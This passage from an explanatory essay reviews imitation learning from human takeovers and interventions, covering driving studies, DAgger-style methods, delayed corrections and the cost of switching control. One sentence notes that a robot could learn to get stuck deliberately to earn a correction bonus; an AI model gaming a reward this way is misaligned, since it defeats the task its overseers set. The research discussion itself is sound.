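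Cohen and colleagues' imitator avoids one form of this mistake because its own actions never change the weights. But a candidate policy that ignores the query record still treats the program's opening as the woman's choice and predicts 90 per cent.

The boxes also show how an environment can be unfair. The expert always finds the prize in box 1, but the program finds the frog there half the time, because the expert knew something the program didn't. Similarly, clients may get their work on time because the woman checks her diary before accepting a job. A program that copied her acceptances perfectly could still miss the deadlines.

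Ortega and colleagues point out that the mistake disappears or becomes small when nothing relevant is hidden, or when the observations soon reveal what is. A language model acting as the demonstrator comes closer to this than a person does, because its probabilities depend only on the text it receives. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that chat-style models, which have had further training after learning to predict text, produce much more predictable output when they continue their own text. This difference depends only on the text, so two identical texts still get identical probabilities. The exception would be a model that plans in reasoning the log leaves out, because its plan would be private, as the woman's is.

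### Not having seen enough, and going along

Incomplete awareness also makes a person's actions after a takeover a poor sample of how they would otherwise drive. Someone who has been driving for the last minute has seen things that someone who has been playing Tetris has not, even if the logged positions and speeds are the same for both.

Madigan, Louw and Merat (2018), in *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation*, compared how the same 29 people overtook in one drive by hand and in another where the car drove itself and they had to take control each time they overtook. In each drive, on a simulated motorway, a slower car pulled in ahead 12 times and the driver had to overtake it.

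| | Driving by hand | After taking control |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the driver signalled | 6.00 s | 7.08 s |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 0.73 m/s² | 0.88 m/s² |
| Spread of position across the road | 1.39 m | 1.45 m |

Their speed also varied more after they took control, and practice did not make it steadier. The difference in sideways acceleration shrank over the last six manoeuvres but did not disappear.

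The drivers chose when to take over, had no other task, and met no traffic in the overtaking lane, so a real deferral would probably change their driving more. However, Madigan and colleagues note that the controls may account for part of the sharpness of the manoeuvre. Most drivers switched the automation off by turning the wheel more than 2 degrees, which can itself start the manoeuvre with a jerk. Whatever the cause, a car trained to copy these takeovers would start overtaking later and swerve harder than the same people do when they drive by hand.

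No single correction would fix labels taken from actions after a takeover, because the takeover's effect wears off faster for some people than for others. *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors* reports that drivers' understanding, decisions and control recover gradually after emergency takeovers, and that some drivers take much longer than others.

Experiments on writing assistants suggest that deference to the machine's text is another cause, but only part of that deference counts as unfairness. The woman is fair if a warm paragraph would sway her equally whether she or the program wrote it. She is unfair if she treats the paragraph differently because the program wrote it, either by assuming that the program must have had a reason for the warmth or by leaving its sentences in to avoid the work of deleting them.

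Hiding the query record from her would not make her fair, because she remembers what she wrote and why. It might work for a letter she began so long ago that she has forgotten her intentions, because she would then approach her own opening much as she approaches the program's.

Sometimes the person cannot see the machine's plan. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot and corrected it whenever they wanted. When measured against a separately trained policy for each task, their corrections were worse than ordinary demonstrations. The robots' final policies also preferred different actions from the ones people had shown. Teegavarapu and colleagues suggest that people were often correcting towards another workable strategy, such as grasping an object from the left when the robot was learning to grasp it from the right.

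### Late labels and hard cases

Takeover data have other faults that designers could easily confuse with unfairness, and that need different remedies.

One problem is that labels arrive late. In Gold and colleagues' simulator, the car travelled another 70 to 130 metres on average between the tone and the driver's first deliberate input. A log that pairs the input with the car's position at that instant will partly match the driver's response to the wrong piece of road. The designer can correct for this by shifting the timestamps, but that doesn't supply a missing plan. In the letter example, the text waits for the woman, so her label is never late, but she can still lack the plan.

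The lag is less regular when people decide for themselves when to step in. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people stepped in when the robot had recently made little progress, even though its latest action was about as good as at other moments. The correction therefore appears in the log some time after the mistake that prompted it, and the delay varies.

Another problem is that systems ask about hard cases. Suppose the woman refuses 70 per cent of all requests for money, but the program asks her only about unusual ones, and she refuses 40 per cent of those. A designer who took 40 per cent as her general rate would be wrong, even though each label could be a clean sample of what she does with that particular request.

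Cohen and colleagues' method can handle hard cases because it scores each candidate on the exact history in which the demonstrator acted, and the decision to query depends only on that history. Leaving out the easy cases slows learning without biasing it. The method protects less well against bias when people choose when to step in, since their choice may depend on something that isn't in the log.

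### How a small distortion could add up

Cohen and colleagues' guarantee about unlikely events covers only fair demonstrators, but their argument extends to slightly unfair ones.

In the fair case, suppose the demonstrator takes some action with probability p. If the true policy is in the top set, the imitator takes that action on its own with probability at most p, because it uses the lowest probability in the set. A query adds θ × p, so the total is at most (1 + θ) × p. In the loan example, if candidate A is the true policy, the program and the woman together lend part of the money with a probability of 20 + 0.2 × 20 = 24 per cent, which is 1.2 times the true 20 per cent. Multiplying the factors for all the steps gives a limit on how much more likely any sequence of events can become.

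Now suppose that the woman's probabilities shift when the program wrote the prefix, and that no action ever becomes more than c times as likely as it would be after the same words from her own hand. Each step then contributes up to c × (1 + θ). After t steps, as long as the environment is fair and the true policy stays in the top set,

P(event with the imitator) ≤ cᵗ × (1 + θ₁) × … × (1 + θₜ) × P(event with the demonstrator alone)

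If the event can happen in several ways, the θ's are from the way that gives the largest product. Theorem 5 changes correspondingly, with cᵗ times the demonstrator's probability replacing that probability alone.

With c = 1.01, a distortion of at most 1 per cent per step, the extra factor after 1,000 steps is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. If the woman working alone would cause some disaster with a probability of one in a million, the limit rises to about 2 per cent before including the factors for the queries. After about 1,390 steps, the limit exceeds 100 per cent and no longer rules anything out.

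This is an upper limit, and real events will usually stay far below it. An event reaches the limit only if all 1,000 steps favour it by the full 1 per cent. But probabilities add up to 1, so making one action likelier makes others less likely, and most events can come about through many different combinations of actions.

Suppose each of 1,000 short replies is equally likely to be firm or soft, and the program's text then raises the chance of a soft one from 50 to 50.5 per cent. The chance that all 1,000 are soft rises 21,000-fold, but from only about 1 in 10³⁰¹. The chance that more than 550 are soft, which someone might notice, rises roughly threefold, from about 0.07 to 0.2 per cent.

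The exponent is also smaller if only some steps are distorted. With 20 distorted steps out of 1,000, the extra factor is 1.22. A designer can't find the number of distorted steps just by counting queries, because a program that has learned from takeover labels repeats the distortion in the steps it takes on its own.

The ceiling, c, can also be higher than 1.01. In the freelance example, acceptance rises from 10 to 50 per cent after the kind opening, so c is 5 in a single step. If a person would never do something when working alone but sometimes does it after a takeover, no value of c is large enough and the guarantee fails.

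Small values are no easier to deal with, because they are hard to measure. An experiment would need about 157,000 replies in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift from 50 to 50.5 per cent. So a designer could run a large, careful study, find no sign of unfairness, and still have no useful guarantee over 1,000 steps.

### When the takeover policy is the right one to learn

One could reply that 50 per cent is the correct lesson, because the program will always be continuing its own openings and so should learn what the woman does after those.

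Ortega and colleagues' analysis supports this. Their remedy for self-delusion is to let the program act while an expert says, at every step, what they would do next. Like takeover labels, these labels come from the program's own episodes, and the program learns the probabilities with the *do* from them. They argue that when the expert knows something hidden, such labels are necessary, and that recorded demonstrations cannot replace them, however many there are, without further assumptions about what is hidden.

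Swamy and colleagues prove a version of this for tasks in which the hidden fact stays the same throughout an episode. A learner that gets labels on its own episodes eventually does about as well as the expert, provided that the observations eventually reveal the hidden fact and the learner can recover from early mistakes. A learner that only studies the expert's episodes may not do as well. In one setting of the five-option task, it picked an option at random and was still repeating it after 2,000 steps, so it was right one time in five.

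Recordings of people working alone can even be the less reliable source. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) describes a pilot flying a small drone in a steady wind. The wind pushes the drone to the left and also turns its recorded heading further left, so a system trained on the recording may learn to turn left whenever it is on the left. If one could ask the pilot what to do in that position, the wind would not affect the answer.

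Whether asking helps therefore depends on what is hidden. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) separates hidden factors that the expert can see from those that the expert cannot. A designer wants to remove the wind's effect because the pilot didn't choose the wind, but a takeover label also removes the effect of the woman's plan, which is the reason for her letter.

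The reply is strongest when nobody can change the prefix any more and the person understood the situation before acting. If the program has already sent a client two messages and a woman has to write the third, it doesn't matter what she would have said in the first. Likewise, if a driver takes over in the right-hand lane, it doesn't matter which lane he would have chosen. An unsent letter meets the second condition if the woman reads it properly, but fails the first because she could still delete everything. In that case, the designer presumably wants the letter she would have written herself.

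The reply also doesn't restore the guarantee about disasters, because judging each action only from the point already reached can overlook the actions that led there. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) gives the example of a system that blunders into a state where every action is equally bad and, by that standard, performs perfectly from then on. Likewise, a program could learn exactly how the woman makes the best of a rash promise without learning that she would never have made the promise.

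Plaut and colleagues use the stricter comparison, in which the mentor starts from the same place and acts throughout. They prove that a system can approach the mentor's performance while asking for help less and less often, even when some mistakes are permanent. But in their model the mentor's action depends only on the current state. If the state is just the text of the letter, the model makes the same assumption as fairness, and the woman with the kind opening violates that assumption.

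A designer may reasonably want one policy for continuing the program's drafts and another for deciding what to draft. Training both is only possible if the log shows who wrote what. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends marking which segments the machine controlled and which the person controlled. Suppose the log holds 300 replies in which the woman wrote the kind opening herself and 100 in which the program wrote it, but doesn't mark which are which. A program trained on all 400 would learn that she declines 80 per cent of the time, which is wrong both for replies she opened and for replies the program opened.

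## Training on takeover data

Developers want takeover data despite these faults, because a system trained only on complete human episodes has no data on its own mistakes. Good drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so recordings of them contain almost no examples of getting back from the edge. When the trained car first drifts, it reaches a position its training didn't cover, where it is more likely to make a second mistake and drift further.

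Such mistakes can multiply quickly, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If an imitator errs with probability ε at each step in the kinds of situation the demonstrator encounters, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps on its own, rather than Tε. In one of their examples, an error rate of 1 per cent leads to about 29 mistakes in 100 steps instead of 1.

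The problem appeared in two video games. In a kart-racing game, a program trained on recordings of a person's laps kept falling off the track, which floats in space. More laps didn't help because they were so similar. In Super Mario Bros., another program was trained on the play of a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The trained program often got stuck against an obstacle because it had no examples of getting unstuck.

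### Labelling afterwards or taking control

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The imitator first learns from ordinary demonstrations. It then does the task itself, and the demonstrator labels each situation it reached with the action they would have taken. The developers add these labels to all the earlier data, retrain the imitator and repeat. On the kart track, with one lap per round, the imitator stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

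DAgger's guarantee replaces T²ε with roughly uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the demonstrator takes over immediately. If the demonstrator can recover within a few steps, u is small. If the mistake is permanent, as when a client leaves for good, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for plain demonstrations.

The timing of a takeover also affects training on text. In *PIVOT* (2026), a teacher helped a student model learn logic puzzles, either writing from the start or taking over partway through the student's attempt. The student's average score on Minesweeper was 14.8 when the teacher wrote from the start and 19.3 when the teacher took over after 512 tokens (words or parts of words). The Minesweeper score fell to 12.5 at the latest takeover point, though scores on another puzzle, Survo, rose slightly with the longer wait.

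In its simplest form, DAgger gives the demonstrator no control over the system. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) object in *HG-DAgger* that people steer by turning the wheel, seeing how the car responds and adjusting, but someone labelling a car's drive turns a wheel that does nothing. In another version, a weighted random choice at each step determines whether the car carries out the person's action or the system's. The wheel then works only some of the time, which feels like a lag, and people overcorrect.

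HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger) lets the person take full control whenever they think the car is in danger, and keep it until they hand it back. Only the stretches the person drove are used as training labels. A takeover the person starts without being asked is an *intervention*, and most of the robotics evidence is about interventions. The person intervening has already been watching, so they know more about the situation than a driver who has just looked up from a tablet.

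Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. The HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the policy trained on demonstrations alone had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers are too small to prove much. They also warn that the method doesn't suit tasks where the person cannot quickly notice danger and react, which would rule out most drivers of a level 3 car.

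Labelling afterwards works better for the letter than for the car, because the text stays the same while the woman thinks, and typing doesn't require a feel for the controls. She could go through a letter the program had finished and write what she would have put at each point. But every label would continue from the program's words, so she would never start from her own plan.

In *Compliant Residual DAgger* (2025), the person holds a handle on a robot arm and pushes the arm while the robot's policy keeps running, and the system records the difference the person made. The person can feel what the robot is doing and does not have to take over from a standstill.

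### Using the timing of an intervention

HG-DAgger discards everything the system did before the person stepped in. A system trained this way could copy the person's recoveries perfectly and still keep getting into trouble, because nothing in the data discourages it. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, therefore use the timing as well. They sort the steps into three groups, which can overlap:

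- Steps where the person left the system alone count as good enough, even if the person would have acted differently.
- The last steps before the person stepped in count as bad. For their model car this meant 15 steps, or about 3 metres.
- The person's own steps are actions to copy. The first few can also count as bad situations, because the car is still in trouble.

The system learns a score that is low for good-enough steps and high for bad ones, and that ranks the person's action ahead of the alternatives. On a sharp right turn, HG-DAgger needed 223 steps of human control to stop crashing, and the new method needed 311. But HG-DAgger learned to weave, because most of its training data showed a person rescuing the car, and it steered as if it were always recovering. Its jerkiness, measured by changes in steering angle, was 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for the new method and 0.0114 for a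 person.

Bi, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Navigation by Imitation in a Pedestrian-Rich Environment*, tried another approach with a small robot car on a university campus. Their system stored the steps just before each intervention in a buffer and changed their labels to reflect the person's correction. They did this because people need time to react and the mistake probably began several steps earlier. Spreading the correction back in a straight line worked better than the two curves they tried. This helps with late labels, but the back-dated actions are guesses, since nobody chose them.

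*MILE* (2025) describes several other methods, which give different weights to the robot's steps and the person's. If the person chose 5 steps in every 100, each of theirs would need a weight of 19 to balance the robot's 95. Reweighting also magnifies any errors in the labels. In the unmarked log of 400 replies with the kind opening, giving the 100 takeovers a weight of 3 would lower the program's learned rate of declining from 80 to 70 per cent, further from the woman's own rate of 90 per cent.

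### When the person steps in late

All these methods require a rough estimate of when the trouble began. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, study what happens when the person takes over late. If someone grabs the controls just before a robot hits a tree, the robot learns how to avoid the tree at the last moment but not how to stay on the path. People may be slow because they are distracted, small errors take time to show, or they have come to trust the system to correct itself.

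Their model assumes that the person has an internal sense of how bad each action is. The person adds up this cost over the last w steps and steps in when the total exceeds a threshold, α:

c(step t − w) + … + c(step t) > α

Suppose a drifting car adds a penalty of 0.3 per step, and a person takes over once the total exceeds their threshold. Someone with a threshold of 1 takes over at the fourth step, and someone with a threshold of 3 at the eleventh. A sudden error with a penalty of 3.5 makes both take over immediately.

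The designer can't observe these costs, and people are poor at putting exact numbers on them. Zhu and colleagues instead asked the person to rate each intervention from 1, for a minor mistake, to 4, for a car that had already crashed or that the person could no longer save. The person can give the ratings once all the driving is over.

The ratings allow comparisons between stretches of driving. A stretch that ended in an intervention at threshold 3 must have had a cost above 3, so it was worse than an uninterrupted stretch at threshold 2, whose cost must have been 2 or less. If the uninterrupted stretch had the higher threshold, the two could not be ranked, because a more tolerant supervisor might have let a worse stretch pass.

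The system then learns a cost for each action that agrees with these comparisons. If the learned costs of two stretches add up to C₁ and C₂, the probability that the first is worse is

P = exp(C₁) / (exp(C₁) + exp(C₂))

With total costs of 3 and 1, the formula gives a probability of 88 per cent. Training adjusts the costs until the formula gives a high probability to each comparison that should hold. Zhu and colleagues also added random errors to the person's recorded actions and trained the system to assign each altered action a cost equal to the size of its error. Finally, they trained the policy to copy the person wherever there were labels and to keep the learned cost low everywhere.

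People supervised the car in three simulated driving tasks. A run ended early if the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

| Task | Measure | HG-DAgger | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Distance covered (simulator units) | 510 | 928 |
| Highway | Runs that ended early | 85% | 34% |
| Roundabout | Task completed | 61% | 72% |
| Roundabout | Runs that ended early | 36% | 24% |
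| Intersection | Task completed | 52% | 51% |
| Intersection | Runs that ended early | 45% | 40% |

The highway gain is large, though it came from more than 2,200 interventions, the most in any of the tasks. The new method also had ratings and some extra runs that nobody supervised, which HG-DAgger lacked. On the highway, 50 per cent of runs ended early without the extra runs, and 58 per cent did when rough ratings replaced the person's own. At the intersection, the car completed the turn no more often, perhaps because other simulated cars sometimes crashed and blocked the road.

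Spencer and colleagues' method failed in every highway run. It treats a lack of intervention as approval, so when a supervisor is slow to intervene, it counts a lot of bad driving as approved. On the other two tasks, its runs ended early slightly less often than HG-DAgger's.

These driving results don't show how much harm the delay did, because all the methods learned from late interventions. The direct evidence that delay does harm comes from a separate test by Zhu and colleagues on Humanoid, a simulated human-like body. Humanoid is too hard for people to control, so a program played the demonstrator. HG-DAgger learned from data sets of equal size, and its average reward fell from 4,165 with prompt interventions to 3,714 with a medium delay and 3,343 with a long one.

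The method also assumes that everything the person does after taking control is ideal, and assigns it a cost of zero. In Madigan and colleagues' study, drivers swerved harder after taking over than when they drove by hand, which suggests otherwise. A designer could relax this assumption by treating the first seconds of human control as uncertain.

Late corrections can still be useful. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave the operator of a real robot arm a headset that showed where the arm was about to move, so that the operator could step in before an error. They compared this with ordinary supervision, where the operator watched the arm and usually stepped in later. They then used HG-DAgger to train the robot on five episodes of early corrections, five of late ones, or two early and three late. The table gives the share of 25 trials that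 succeeded.

| Task | Late | Early | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a banana | 56% | 56% | 60% |
| Fold a towel | 48% | 40% | 52% |
| Put a carrot in a pot | 24% | 28% | 36% |
| Put a lemon in a drawer | 20% | 36% | 60% |

Each trial counts for 4 percentage points, so only the lemon task shows a big difference. Early corrections had a clearer effect on style, with the robots making about a tenth as many unnecessary recovery movements. The mixture probably did best because the late corrections showed how to get out of trouble and the early ones how to avoid it. But whether to mix them depends on the training method. When Jiang and colleagues trained the robot to prefer the person's action over the movement it had been planning, early corrections beat late ones on every task, and the mixture did worst.

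### A procedure for the data

A team that plans to train on takeovers could do the following:

1. Record who chose each action. In a letter this means word by word, since the woman may change half of a sentence that the program wrote.
2. Record the time of the takeover request, the person's first deliberate input and the moment they hand back control. If nobody asked them to step in, record that too, and ask later how late they were.
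3. Set aside the settling period, when the person is in control but not yet acting normally.
4. Keep some complete human episodes for comparison.
5. Give the model the authorship of each past action as an input.
6. Test whether labels from takeovers differ from labels in the complete episodes.

The team needs to estimate the length of the settling period from data. For a car, they could plot steering variability against time since takeover and see when it matches that of manual driving on the same road. The older simulator work suggests that this could take 20 to 40 seconds. The team should store labels from the settling period separately instead of deleting them, because they may be the only human examples of the emergency. When a query asks for a single action, the entire label falls within the settling period, so setting it aside would leave no data, and the comparison with complete episodes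 matters most for these queries.

The person should do a randomly chosen set of episodes alone. If the program picks them, they will be the easy ones, and the comparison will confuse the effect of takeover with task difficulty. The woman might write one letter in 20 from a blank page, selected at random before the program processes the request. The program should also occasionally defer at random on requests it could have handled, so that some takeover labels come from ordinary requests.

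If its inputs include who wrote the opening, a single model can learn that she declines 90 per cent of offers after a kind opening she wrote and 50 per cent after one the program wrote. This input must also be accurate when the program is running. If the designer labels one of the program's openings as hers, the program will again treat its own choice as evidence of her plans.

The test in step 6 needs two comparisons. The first, between her choices after the same words by different authors, shows whether she is a *fair demonstrator*. The second, between the overall rates with and without the program, shows whether its drafts change what she decides. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of 90 against 50 per cent requires only about 20 replies of each kind. For a gap of 90 against 80 per cent, it requires about 200, which could mean years of letters for one person. A small team may therefore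 have to assume some gap that it cannot measure.

### Robots that improved anyway

Few robotics teams take these precautions, but their robots still improve. In *Pixel-UMI* (2026), a robot trained on human demonstrations completed on average 7 per cent of the work in folding a box and hanging up a jacket. After one round of corrections it completed 51 per cent, and after a second 80 per cent. Each round let the robot get further into the task, so people could correct the mistakes that came later. When trained on the interventions alone, without its own part of those episodes, the robot completed 70 per cent.

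*PathTime-VLA* (2026) reports that corrections helped most with the precise contact needed to insert a part, where the robot was weakest, and not on the longest task. In *RoboPrompt* (2026), each round of corrections raised the success rate and reduced how much people had to steer in the next round.

*DeMaVLA* (2026), which trains robots to fold clothes, treats a falling rate of intervention as a sign that the robot needs less new data. Zhu and colleagues' point about trust applies here. People may step in less because the robot has improved or because they have become more tolerant of its mistakes. Having a second person review a sample of the episodes without interventions would help distinguish the two causes.

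*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes what is probably the best-known recent system. Its robots make espresso, assemble boxes and fold laundry. A separate model estimates whether each recorded action brought success closer, and the action is labeled "positive" or "negative" accordingly in the training data. When the robot is working, the developers can ask it for "positive" actions. On the espresso task and the harder laundry task, the full method more than doubled successful runs per hour.

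Amin and colleagues mark every human correction "positive", whatever the estimate. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) does the same for robots in shops. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if people always correct well, but also that intervening is "a disruptive event" and that even skilled operators vary in quality. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes. The robots also learned from their own unassisted attempts, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the corrections.

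### How biased labels can still help

The corrections in such data can be poor. Teegavarapu and colleagues scored actions by how long the rest of the task would take, with 1 for the best action and 2 for one that doubled the time. Ordinary demonstrations averaged 1.91 and corrections 3.16. The robot ended up further from its goal in 30 per cent of the stretches that people controlled. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 per cent of corrections, depending on the participant.

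They therefore used corrections as hints about what to try. Their robots learned mainly by trial and error, with a reward for finishing the task and a small bonus for actions that people had taken. The bonus has less effect as people step in less often, so the task reward ultimately determines what the robots learn.

If the bonus spread to the steps before the correction, the robot would learn to get stuck in order to earn it. Teegavarapu and colleagues prevented this by keeping two value estimates, one with the bonus and one without, and using only the one without it to judge what would happen later. In a test where a robot had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, their method succeeded in 50 per cent of trials, while a method that combined trial and error with direct copying of the corrections never succeeded.

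Biased labels can also help when there is little other data. Suppose the woman refuses 70 per cent of requests for money when she writes alone, but 55 per cent when she takes over from a warm opening. A program trained on only 10 of her solo letters will typically misjudge her solo refusal rate by about 14 points, by chance. A program trained on 100 takeovers will be off by about 16 points, nearly all of it bias. Averaging the two estimates, with slightly more weight on the solo letters, reduces the typical error to about 11 points. With 200 solo letters, the typical error is about 3 points without any takeovers, and the takeovers should get only about 4 per cent of the weight. The right weight depends on the size of the bias, which can be measured only by comparing the takeovers with her solo letters.

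The robotics results are less applicable than they seem to a program that answers a woman's job offers, because a robot's success can be checked directly. If the robot has to put a bottle in a pocket, success depends only on whether the bottle ends up there, not on which side the robot grasped it from. Trial and error can therefore correct a bad label. The woman's program has to match her choices, and a finished letter doesn't show whether it did. If the program accepts half the offers when she would have accepted one in ten, every reply will still be polite and complete.

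## Choosing where to hand over and for how long

Suppose the letter-writing program gets stuck at the eighth sentence. It could request that one sentence from the woman and then carry on, or have her keep writing until its confidence recovers. It could also leave the rest of the letter to her, or discard its draft and have her start from the beginning.

Single queries minimize her typing, and some robots already use them. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes robots that request a one-step correction when the probabilities for their next action are too spread out. But she has to reorient herself in the letter for every query, so short takeovers save her time only if she can do that quickly.

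### Going back to unfinished desk work

Psychologists who study interruptions measure *resumption lag*, the time between the end of an interruption and the person's first action on the task they had left. In *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis had people program a video recorder and repeatedly switched them to another task. People resumed more slowly after longer and more demanding interruptions. This fits the theory that a goal fades from memory, fastest at first, unless the person rehearses it. On that theory, adding 25 seconds to a 5-second interruption should delay resumption more than adding 25 seconds to a 3-minute one.

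Real work takes longer to resume than laboratory tasks. In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber analysed logs of about 10,000 sessions by 85 programmers. They counted a new session after any break of at least 15 minutes. In sessions that included editing, programmers made their first edit within a minute only 10 per cent of the time, and took more than half an hour about 30 per cent of the time. When they returned to the block of code they had last edited, they started within a minute 35 per cent of the time.

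Some of that time was probably ordinary debugging, since the logs record only when people typed. But most of these programmers were presumably returning to their own work, whereas someone who takes over an automated system's draft has no memory of writing it. DeLine and Parnin (2010), in *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks*, surveyed 371 programmers and found that they relied heavily on notes to resume their work.

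Memory is also less useful if the task has changed in the meantime. In Labonté and Vachon's *Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions* (2021), 110 people tracked moving dots, which were hidden but kept moving while the people did arithmetic for 5, 15 or 30 seconds. Those with better working memory located the dots more accurately after every length of interruption. Those who were good at visual search resumed faster, but only after 15 or 30 seconds, presumably because they then had to inspect the screen as well as remember it. Similarly, if the program keeps writing a letter between queries, the woman has to read the new sentences however good her memory is.

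There is less evidence about people who take over from software agents. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people doing 400 tasks on websites with an agent they could stop at any time. On the set tasks, the person took an average of 1.6 steps in 24 seconds, while the agent took 7.1 steps in 93 seconds. About 15 seconds per human step seems quick, but these people were supervising the agent and chose when to step in. Someone called away from other work by a notification would need longer.

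The most detailed measurements come from programs taking over from other programs. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a coding agent at 181 points in 75 tasks and gave its unfinished code to a successor agent. With only the code, the successor needed a median of 49 to 175 events (actions and their results), depending on the model. Notes from the first agent reduced this by 20 to 46 per cent, and a full log by 57 to 59 per cent. The notes improved the success rate less consistently.

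A language model doesn't get tired or lose its train of thought, so these percentages may not apply to people. Still, the successor faced the same problem a person would, because it could see the code but not why the first agent had changed it.

### Fewer and longer takeovers

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, include the cost of switching in their measure of how much a robot burdens its supervisor:

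B = L × C + D

C is the number of switches in an episode, counting both directions, and L is the time each switch takes. D is the number of actions the person performs, each taking one unit of time. Ten takeovers of two actions each take 20L + 20 units, and two takeovers of ten actions each take 4L + 20. If a switch takes as long as five actions, the totals are 120 and 40.

LazyDAgger modifies an older method, SafeDAgger, which predicts how far the robot's next action would differ from the person's. SafeDAgger gives the person control when the predicted difference rises above a threshold and returns control to the robot when it falls below it. If the predicted difference hovers around the threshold, control keeps switching between them.

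LazyDAgger uses a higher threshold to start a takeover than to end it. It decides when to end the takeover using the real difference between the person's action and the robot's, which the robot can calculate once it sees what the person does. Suppose the differences over seven steps are 9, 11, 9, 11, 8, 5 and 3. With a single threshold of 10, the person takes over twice, for one action each time. If a takeover starts above 10 and ends below 4, the person takes over once and performs six actions. If a switch takes as long as L actions, the total burden is 4L + 2 in the first case and 2L + 6 in the second, so the longer takeover is less of a burden only if a switch takes longer than two actions.

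In three simulated walking and running tasks, LazyDAgger needed 79, 56 and 46 per cent fewer switches than SafeDAgger and performed at least as well. It saved supervisor time overall only if a switch took longer than 0, 4.3 and 7.6 actions, respectively. The supervisor was another program, so the results show how often control would change hands but not how long a person would need for each switch.

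A person did supervise the physical test, in which a robot had to smooth, align and fold a crumpled cloth. Hoque and colleagues ran ten trials of each method without further training.

| | No takeovers | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful trials | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Switches in all ten trials | – | 53 | 21 |
| Human actions | – | 34 | 43 |
| Robot actions | 119 | 108 | 47 |

LazyDAgger needed 9 more human actions than SafeDAgger but 32 fewer switches, so it took less human time overall if a switch took longer than 9/32 (about 0.28) of an action. Nearly any real switch would take longer than that. The extra human actions also seem to have helped. SafeDAgger often took control back before the person had finished the difficult part, and five of its eight failures came from using up the 15 actions allowed.

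During training, LazyDAgger also adds random noise to the supervisor's actions so that the robot encounters more situations. Hoque and colleagues used this noise with simulated supervisors but left it out of the physical test. Unlike a simulated supervisor, a person might find it unpleasant to control a robot that does not quite follow their commands.

### Deciding when to hand back

The formula leaves out the effect on the person's other work. In Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues' *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), ten people supervised three simulated robots that threaded rings over pegs, and played a card-matching game whenever no robot needed them. The paper's method requests a takeover when the situation is unfamiliar or the robot is unlikely to succeed, and the designer limits how often it can do so.

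| Average per session | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Human actions | 234 | 220 | 179 |
| Rings threaded | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Card pairs matched | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 |

People matched far more cards with ThriftyDAgger than with LazyDAgger, though the number of takeovers differed by only about two. The better timing of the takeovers probably mattered as much as their number, since the robots also succeeded more often and spent less time waiting.

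Longer takeovers don't always save time, however. When one person trained a single robot on the same task, ThriftyDAgger used 0.88 takeovers and 43.6 human actions per successful episode, compared with 1.46 and 13.2 for LazyDAgger. By these figures, ThriftyDAgger would take less of the person's time only if each takeover added more time than about 52 actions. But it trained the robot better. The robot later succeeded without help in 73 of 100 trials, compared with 48 for LazyDAgger.

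Ending a takeover when the person and the machine agree works badly if there are several good ways to continue. Biré, Kobanda and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation*, point out that people vary, so a difference between two actions may mean nothing. For example, a person might write "I'm afraid we can't" where the program would have written "Sorry, but no". Biré and colleagues instead measure how unfamiliar the situation is and leave the person in control until the situation has looked familiar for a set number of steps in a row.

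In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) use earlier interventions to train a system to predict when a person would step in and to request a takeover at those points. The system makes fewer requests as it improves. They report a 40 per cent improvement over ThriftyDAgger in takeover cost. In their driving example, a fixed uncertainty threshold did not trigger a request for help when a car ahead turned suddenly, but did trigger one on a bend that the system could already manage.

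Older methods had difficulty handing control back to a real robot. In *AutoIntervene*, Tang and Zhi (2026) moved a box by 5 centimetres while a robot was trying to open its lid. Their version of LazyDAgger handed over to a person in only four of ten trials and never took control back, because the person's recovery kept differing from what the robot proposed. Their version of Biré and colleagues' method kept returning control to the person immediately after taking it back. AutoIntervene switched correctly both ways in all ten trials. It compares the robot's view and proposed movement with successful runs, and calibrates separate thresholds for handing over and taking back. Tang and Zhi adapted the older methods to their own robot and tested only one task, so those methods may do better elsewhere.

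### A letter of 20 sentences

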